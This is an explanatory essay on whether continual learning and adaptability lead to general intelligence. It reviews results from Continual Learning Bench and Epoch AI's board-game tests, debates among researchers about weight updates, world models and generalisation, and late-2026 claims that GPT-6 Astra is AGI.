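The most detailed results come from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Tencent's CL-bench. Its six series contain 301 tasks and cover software repairs, radio signals, medical studies, databases, poker and furniture sales. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

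In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored in tables with obscure names. It has to discover, for example, that prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

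The main measure expresses the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

If a system averages 0.40 out of 1 without memory and 0.55 with it, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement. The best system's gain was about 25%. The table lists the gains for three models with different kinds of memory.

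| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notes the model writes for itself | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Coding agent that summarises its history | 23.9% | 14.6% | Not tested |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves memories | Not tested | 20.2% | Not tested |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | Not tested | 8.6% | Not tested |

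Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history did beat ACE, the most expensive system at about $63 a run, but Mem0 matched the full history with the same model at nearly the same cost. In late November, the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, showed a gain of 22.4% for Mem0 and 18.9% for the full history, but the margins of error are too wide to clearly favor either. A better model didn't always learn more. With its full history, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

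The gains varied widely between tasks. The top system learned most clearly from the sales forecasts and radio scans, and barely at all from the medical studies, software repairs and poker. GPT-5.4 with its full history improved mostly through repeated practice under the same conditions, and gained almost nothing on the first task after each change of conditions.

Asawa's talk for Snorkel AI, *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), gives examples of how the agents failed. One overestimated bed frame sales, lowered its prediction too far, and then returned to its original number instead of trying one in between. Another dismissed useful medical data because it misidentified the kind of study the data came from.

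The benchmark is limited evidence in the wider dispute because its longest series has only 120 tasks, and keeping everything in the prompt may work less well over thousands. It also has no results for methods that update weights and no human scores yet. It measures how well knowledge carries over to new conditions, but does not retest the first tasks at the end.

Other evidence is more favourable to organised memory. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent that rebuilds its prompt for every decision from rules, summaries of past games and a library of tactics. The agent won three of ten games without the library and six of ten with it. With so few games, the difference could easily be due to chance.

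### Models released since September 2026

The November leaderboard has no model released since September, but Epoch AI has tested newer ones on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that three leading models played the opening section 30 times without improving. They took notes but kept using much the same decks of cards. Even a guide with an experienced player's advice raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21.

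Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now calculates a learning score by comparing runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two, using the better result from the final two playthroughs of each run. In July, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

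GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores in over half its attempts, which Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) attributes to a single card that avoids much of the game's difficulty. The best human player used it too. Epoch AI has since banned the card to measure learning across the whole game. Finding such a card through practice would be a real form of learning, but a high final score doesn't show whether the model needed the practice to find it.

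An outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. Epoch AI accepts that a better set-up might produce more learning, but it wants to measure whether models can organise their own notes. The newer gains are good evidence that models are getting better at this, but weaker evidence of lasting learning, because each run covers one game and the model doesn't return to it after doing something else.

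### Does AGI need lasting learning?

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that developers wouldn't solve it within a few years. Transformer reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that it was a major obstacle. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis also named continual learning and memory among the missing pieces, but he now expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide (*Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). Patel and Hassabis agree that current systems lack continual learning but disagree about how hard it will be to add.

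Khoja and Hiscott tried to estimate that difficulty by sorting the abilities missing from Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI into three groups:

- **Ordinary research and engineering** should be enough for vision, hearing, speed, working memory, on-the-spot reasoning and false statements of fact.
- **A standard breakthrough**, on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, is needed for continual learning.
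- **A paradigm shift**, on the scale of pretrained transformers, probably isn't needed for any of them.

The case for the middle group rests partly on remarks by company leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that existing ideas came close to a solution. Those leaders know about unpublished research, but they also have reasons to sound optimistic. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The results from Continual Learning Bench and Earthborne Rangers show improvement, but not yet a solution.

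A more radical answer is that models don't need to update their weights at all. Patel presents this case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* before arguing against it. The argument is that many employees take about six months to become fully useful, so a model might catch up if its prompt could hold six months of experience.

The amount of text is a serious problem. If a job produces 10,000 tokens an hour in messages, documents and speech, six months of full-time work comes to about 10 million tokens, roughly ten times the longest prompts that Epoch AI's tests allowed. Longer prompts also don't always help. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher on Earthborne Rangers when the software summarised its history at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until about 880,000, though Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points higher with the longer history.

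Notes reduce how much a model has to remember. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature in OpenAI's coding tool that keeps notes between context windows and lets Astra recover old requirements, failed attempts and test results from earlier messages. This suits facts that are easy to write down, but it may suit skills less well, since reading a page of advice isn't enough to learn the violin.

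Patel mainly objects that storing more history isn't the same as learning from it. People compress experience, which helps them see general patterns, and Patel thinks models need to do the same in their weights. Otherwise, whatever a model learns from one employer's mistakes and habits disappears or stays in a growing archive. But a good set of notes also compresses experience, so the comparison with people doesn't prove that models need to do it in their weights.

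Frequent retraining, perhaps every month, would put that experience into the weights. Anyone who proposes this partly accepts Patel's conclusion and disputes only how quickly the updates have to happen. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik object to relying on engineers for this. In a March 2026 paper covered in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, they propose a control system that would switch a model between learning by watching and learning by acting. Retraining also has to avoid catastrophic forgetting, and employers may not want a shared model to learn from their private data.

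An experiment could settle much of this. Testers would give several hundred related tasks to people, to a model with fixed weights and the best available notes, and to a similar model that updates its weights. The full record of work on these tasks would have to be several times longer than the prompt can hold. A month later, after working on other things, all three would repeat some of the original tasks and try new ones that depend on the same knowledge.

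If the model with notes kept improving as people did and still had the skills a month later, AGI wouldn't need lasting changes to the weights, at least for that kind of work. If it levelled off while the model with changing weights kept improving, Patel would be right that the learning has to be stored in the weights. Asawa also expects weight updates to work better in the long run, but he doubts that many current methods could learn well enough on realistic tasks to make the comparison fair.

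## Deciding whether adaptability is a route to general intelligence

A model that learned new tasks quickly and kept what it learned would be good evidence of progress toward AGI. Showing that adaptability is a route to AGI would take a further argument, because a method can improve for years and still stop short. To claim that the model had already reached AGI, we would need evidence about every other ability that AGI requires.

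### Learning each task or generalizing from others

In 2020, Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, contrasted two ways for an AI to become good at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimize it for each task separately. In the generalization-based approach, it handles new tasks with little or no specific training by drawing on earlier experience. Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, which is a very general technology, although engineers still have to design each way of applying it. The case for the other approach runs roughly like this:

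1. Almost everything people learn through evolution and childhood comes from tasks other than the jobs they do as adults.
2. People do those jobs well anyway, so some skills, such as abstraction, carry over to very different tasks.
3. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned to predict text and could then do other language tasks without fine-tuning.
4. Therefore, training on broad data can give an AI skills that generalize to a wide range of new tasks.

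The first two premises show that a learner can get general skills from unrelated tasks, but not that predicting text is a good enough source of them. GPT-3's language tasks were also much closer to its training than accountancy is to a childhood of games and stories. The step from language tasks to a wide range of tasks is therefore the weakest part of the argument.

Ngo called the two approaches parts of a spectrum, and developers now combine them, so it is hard to tell which one produced a given skill. Brockman offered some evidence of generalization in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI had spent much of 2026 writing "skills" that showed its models how to do things at the company, and he said a number of them now made Astra's work worse because it found better methods without them. If so, Astra needs less task-specific help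 than its predecessors did. But Brockman gave no measurements and was promoting the model.

### One base model for many jobs

Ngo doubted that the task-based approach would lead to superhuman performance on complex tasks, as Eric Drexler had argued. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler described advanced AI as a large collection of services, with no need for a single general agent. Foundation models changed the economics of that picture. Suppose a company wants to automate n tasks:

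- Separate models cost n × c, where c is the cost of training one from scratch.
- A shared model costs F + n × a, where F is the cost of pretraining and a is the cost of adapting the model to one task.

Suppose pretraining a shared model costs $10 billion (F), adapting it to each task costs $1 million (a), and building a separate model for each task costs $100 million (c). The shared model is then cheaper once there are just over 100 tasks. For 1,000 tasks, it costs $11 billion in total, compared with $100 billion for separate models. Once someone has paid for pretraining, automation could spread very quickly from a few tasks to nearly all of them.

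That last step depends on adaptation staying cheap for nearly every task. Adapting to rare programming languages took few resources when agents had an interpreter, but robots have often needed hundreds of demonstrations for each new task. If 100 of the 1,000 tasks each cost as much as a new model, those 100 would cost $10 billion in total, and the other 900 would cost $0.9 billion. The company would automate most of the list quickly and then slow down.

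Drexler's picture is also still partly right. General models cost more to run than small ones, so a company that only needs translation has good reason to compress an adapted model into a small specialized one. The result could be thousands of services built from a few base models. The economic argument explains why developers build general models, but it can't show that any of them will learn everything a person can.

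### Extrapolating from scale

Another argument for the route claim is that models have kept getting better with more size and training, and that this trend will continue until it reaches AGI. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said OpenAI had settled the debate about how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI." The company had just abandoned video generation to concentrate on its language models. But Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment.

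The Remote Labor Index illustrates how much an extrapolation depends on its assumptions. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

A forecaster who wants to know when a model will reach 95% can't determine from two scores which curve to use. A straight line adds about 39 points a year and reaches 95% in spring 2028. An S-shaped curve multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor each year. Those odds rose about 27-fold between the two scores, from 1:39 to about 7:10, and another 27-fold increase would bring them to about 19:1, or 95%, in late 2027. A third curve could pass through the same two scores and level off at 60% because the remaining projects require something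 that current methods don't provide.

Over that year, developers also added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better harnesses, in addition to more training on more data. Marcus objected to *pure* scaling, so the later gains don't clearly refute his objection, but they make it less relevant to what developers are building.

### The first-step fallacy

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, questions whether successes like these lie on a path to AGI at all. Commentators called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 first steps toward something much more general. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. As an argument against the route claim, it goes like this:

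1. An improvement is progress toward a goal only if more improvements of the same kind could reach it.
2. Researchers have often assumed this about AI without showing it.
3. Earlier methods, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, worked well at first and then failed in new situations for lack of common sense.
4. Therefore, a new success, such as quick adaptation, doesn't by itself show that AGI is any closer.

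The argument is sound as a warning, but it doesn't show that any particular method can't lead to general intelligence. One test is whether a method overcomes obstacles that critics named in advance. Mitchell named several, including an infant's basic knowledge of objects and space, and the ability to abstract and draw analogies. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles around much the same abilities, and the descendants of GPT-3 now solve nearly all of the puzzles. This is some evidence of a continuous path to general intelligence, although the models' practice on similar puzzles weakens it.

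Mitchell also expected AI's cycle of booms and "winters", when funding dries up, to continue. No winter had come by September 2026, when Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had risen 106% in a year, to $96 billion. But that growth reflects investment, and earlier booms also attracted plenty of money.

Mitchell also warns about the word "learning". In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that the programs understood. He suggested using a meaningless name such as "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. The same substitution can be applied to claims about quick adaptation. "After five examples, the model did G0034 and its score rose" sounds much less impressive than "the model learned the game". To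 justify the word "learned", a tester would have to show, for example, that the model can use the new knowledge in a different context.

### World models

According to *World Models* (2026), Yann LeCun thinks AI still needs a world model, which fills in missing information about the present and predicts the results of imagined sequences of actions. On this view, an intelligent agent plans by comparing those predictions, while a language model only predicts tokens and has no direct grasp of the physical world. AGI would therefore need a different design, such as LeCun's JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. According to *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025), LeCun says today's AI systems "are all forms of System 1", meaning fast, automatic thought.

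But training on tokens may produce a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites Othello-GPT, a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, which developed internal representations of the game's small world. It also explains how one model can learn both to predict and to act. Suppose the training text lists a situation, an action and a result, such as "glass at the edge of the table; push; glass on the floor". Predicting the result from the situation and the action is world modeling. If the text gives the situation and the desired result first, predicting the action is a way of choosing what to do.

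Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, goes further and argues that language models are already a limited kind of world model. In general, a world model estimates:

p(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is an action and s′ is the next state. In a language model, s is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and s′ is the text with that token added. Dubois describes a series of designs between language models and JEPA, such as predicting several tokens at once or predicting a summary of the text to come. The closer a design is to JEPA, the fewer restrictions it has, but the less it can use the internet's huge supply of text and a network design that suits tokens very well.

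This definition makes every text predictor a world model, however badly it predicts the world, so the definition can't settle whether language models understand physical objects. It does make LeCun's choice look less stark, since developers could change the training gradually instead of starting again.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer* argues that the bottleneck is coordination, because even a good world model doesn't determine where to look, what counts as evidence or when to stop. Some ARC-AGI-3 results fit this view. The same model did far better when its harness preserved its reasoning and summarized its history.

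### Learning from experience and generalizing poorly

Rich Sutton objects that an agent becomes intelligent by acting, observing the results and adjusting, whereas a language model learns to imitate what people have written. If imitation can't replace experience, training on more text won't lead to AGI.

The premise about imitation fits pretraining much better than reinforcement learning, in which a model already learns from the results of its own attempts. But people still choose most of the tasks and decide how to score them, and this learning mostly stops when the company releases the model. Sutton's argument therefore now applies mainly to continual learning.

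Ilya Sutskever thinks models generalize far worse than people. In a 2025 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practiced for 100 hours. If every new skill takes that much practice, developers can keep adding skills without ever producing a system that handles unfamiliar tasks well.

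This argument is about training, and a model that learns slowly during training can still learn quickly afterward. Sutskever's premise looks strongest for models that do well in familiar domains and badly in unfamiliar ones, as Kimi K2.5 did with Python and Brainfuck.

### A claimed proof that learning can't produce AGI

The most sweeping objection is mathematical. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behavior and can use any machine learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program of limited length that meets this standard:

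Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

- s is a situation, and A(s) is the behavior that the program chooses.
- B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set that a person might show in that situation.
- |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a random choice would be human-like.
- ε is a margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast.

If people might do 5 of 100 possible things, a random choice is human-like 5% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even finding a program that does noticeably better than this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. They conclude that current systems' performance can't scale up to human level, and that anything built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind.

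The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a promise that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin toss. The solver has to decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a method that learned from any data, a solver could run it on these examples and see whether it beat chance. Since the problem is intractable, such a method can't exist.

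Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that learns from human behavior, which is highly structured. For example, human chess moves follow the rules of chess. Such a method may exist even if no method can learn from arbitrary data.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks that are plainly possible. With "photographs and their labels" in place of "human behavior", the same steps would prove that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although computers already do this well. The steps would even prove that computers can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

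A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are practically impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps.

Guerzhoy's reply shows that the proof fails, but not that AGI is achievable. Even a sound proof would be about imitating people, and an AI could do an accountant's job without behaving like an accountant. The original argument would therefore need another step to rule out AGI under most of the definitions based on performance or learning.

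### What happened to the predictions

By late 2026, the results supported some of these claims and counted against others:

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo: AI can handle new tasks with little specific training | The best agents learned new games and rare programming languages within a session | Borne out where feedback is quick and exact |
| Brockman: text models will lead to AGI | Text-based models improved greatly, but with reinforcement learning and tools as well as scale | Undecided |
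| Mitchell: things that are easy for people are hard for machines | Language models almost always failed to load a dishwasher | Borne out for housework, much less so for conversation |
| LeCun: language models can't plan with a world model | GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of new games and planned with them, but a humanoid needed a separate controller for balance | Refuted for simple games, open for physical work |
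| Sutskever: models generalize far worse than people | Astra learned games in fewer moves than most people, while weaker models failed in rare programming languages | Refuted for the best models on one kind of task |
| Van Rooij and colleagues: performance can't scale up | The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year | No sign of the limit so far |

Sceptics have been more accurate about physical tasks than about tasks that a model can do entirely on a computer. The claim that adaptability is a route to general intelligence remains a forecast, because every method that has worked so far could still fail to produce the last abilities AGI requires.

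### The claim that language makes a model general

Some people think the forecast is unnecessary because AGI is already here. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued this in 2023, and Agüera y Arcas explained the reasoning to Musser. Predicting text is a single task, but doing it well requires knowledge of grammar and the world, and people can express an endless variety of tasks in text. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

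People are a counterexample, because someone who loses language after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Human language is therefore separate from much of human thought. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such separation, and that they can use other software for tasks they do poorly.

The term "AGI-complete" echoes "NP-complete" from computer science. Calling a problem NP-complete is a precise claim, backed by a proof that a fast solution to it would give a fast solution to every other problem in its class. Agüera y Arcas has examples of broad ability but no comparable proof. A user can ask a language model to do almost anything, including load a dishwasher, but the model may not be able to do it.

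Two other AGI pioneers also disagreed. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn better from less reading. If pretraining counts, this standard would exclude current models, but it isn't a fair requirement for AGI because it requires more than human efficiency. Ben Goertzel said that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark. Doing what an expert can do, but faster, would satisfy many definitions of AGI, so his objection depends mostly on the missing spark.

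### The claim that behavior is enough

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. Part of their case is that models can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Their premise is that performing like an intelligent person across many tests is good evidence of intelligence.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that the same behavior can have very different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as human evaluators did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people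 tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

The second example is more useful because it describes a difference in behavior that a better test can detect. If two systems behaved the same in every situation, including unfamiliar ones, different inner workings would be a weak reason to call only one of them intelligent. The pigeons fail because they can't do anything else with the concept. So Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that a set of benchmark scores isn't enough, but the remedy is a wider range of tests.

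They also object that Chen and colleagues weaken the original meaning of AGI, which required robust performance in new situations. Some of their evidence is already dated. They describe AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as mainly rapid search and recombination of known techniques, and note that some of these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. That explanation does not fit the problems AI solved later in the year.

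### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman gave less of an argument. Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X on September 6, 2026, three days after Astra's launch. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Brockman told Stratechery that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. That is a reasonable claim about a vague term, but no test of Astra could refute it.

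According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, objecting to "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus's own standard is a list of ten tasks he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. In comments on Astra in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten.

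Forrester objects that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence. It has a point about some of them, such as the Oscar-caliber screenplay Roytburg mentions, which very few well-educated adults could write. Learning a new video game within hours, also on the list, is much more reasonable, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models may be getting close to it. But an unfair test would not make Huang right, since Huang didn't propose a better one.

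AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, from Turing's test to physical tasks such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain. It has no direct results for Astra on other abilities in the list.

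Astra's published scores were also uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a weaker ability. Still, such a list can't establish that a model is good at everything. Information Age quoted the AI researcher Toby Walsh as saying there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

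The economist Basil Halperin suggested looking at financial markets instead. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth by a percentage point, inflation-adjusted interest rates should rise by about the same amount. These rates had climbed three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but Astra's launch added little. This test measures only what investors expect. They could be wrong about Astra, or they could correctly believe it is AGI but doubt that companies will use it quickly.

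### Proofs of famous open problems

Some of the best evidence about general ability comes from tasks that nobody designed to test adaptation. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and in December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

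These results show that models can do more than repeat mathematics that people have already done, but they are much weaker evidence of quick adaptation. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, equivalent to one agent running for about 100 years. Mathematics is also a familiar domain for language models, and a proof checker can reliably verify their arguments.

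They also don't settle the claim that AGI has arrived with Astra. As AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra helped to formalize and check it. Separate systems that prove theorems, predict how proteins fold and drive cars are impressive technology, but one system's abilities don't make another general.

### Paid work

Freelance projects are closer to the economic definitions of AGI. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, meaning it matched or beat a professional on about two projects in five. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra, the model Huang had declared to be AGI, scored about 21%. On this evidence, Astra was well short of the standard in OpenAI's charter.

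The comparison disadvantages the models in one way, because the projects come from different trades and each professional only has to be good at one. A well-educated adult who attempted all the projects would probably do badly, perhaps scoring much lower than 41.3%. The index is therefore a better test of whether AI can replace many kinds of specialist than of whether it is as general as one person.

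In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

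These faults matter for adaptation because a new employee usually improves by noticing that a colleague's work is better and copying what makes it good. A model that prefers its own draft can't do that without outside feedback. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, yet Astra averaged 65% on the staff tasks, 17 points less than Fable. The benchmark scores didn't reflect this large difference in how well the two models could do an actual job. However, the tasks come from a single research organization, whose standards may be higher than most employers'.

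### Consistency on easy questions

People expect a generally intelligent system to be dependable on simple things. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 86%.

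A drop of this size could come from ordinary slips, without the model misunderstanding any particular question. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get five in a row right 86% of the time. But small error rates add up in long tasks. With the same 97% chance at each step, a model would complete a job of 50 simple steps without error only about 22% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes.

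But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. This is a problem for the idea that language alone leads to every other ability, because reasoning can't supply a visual detail that the model missed.
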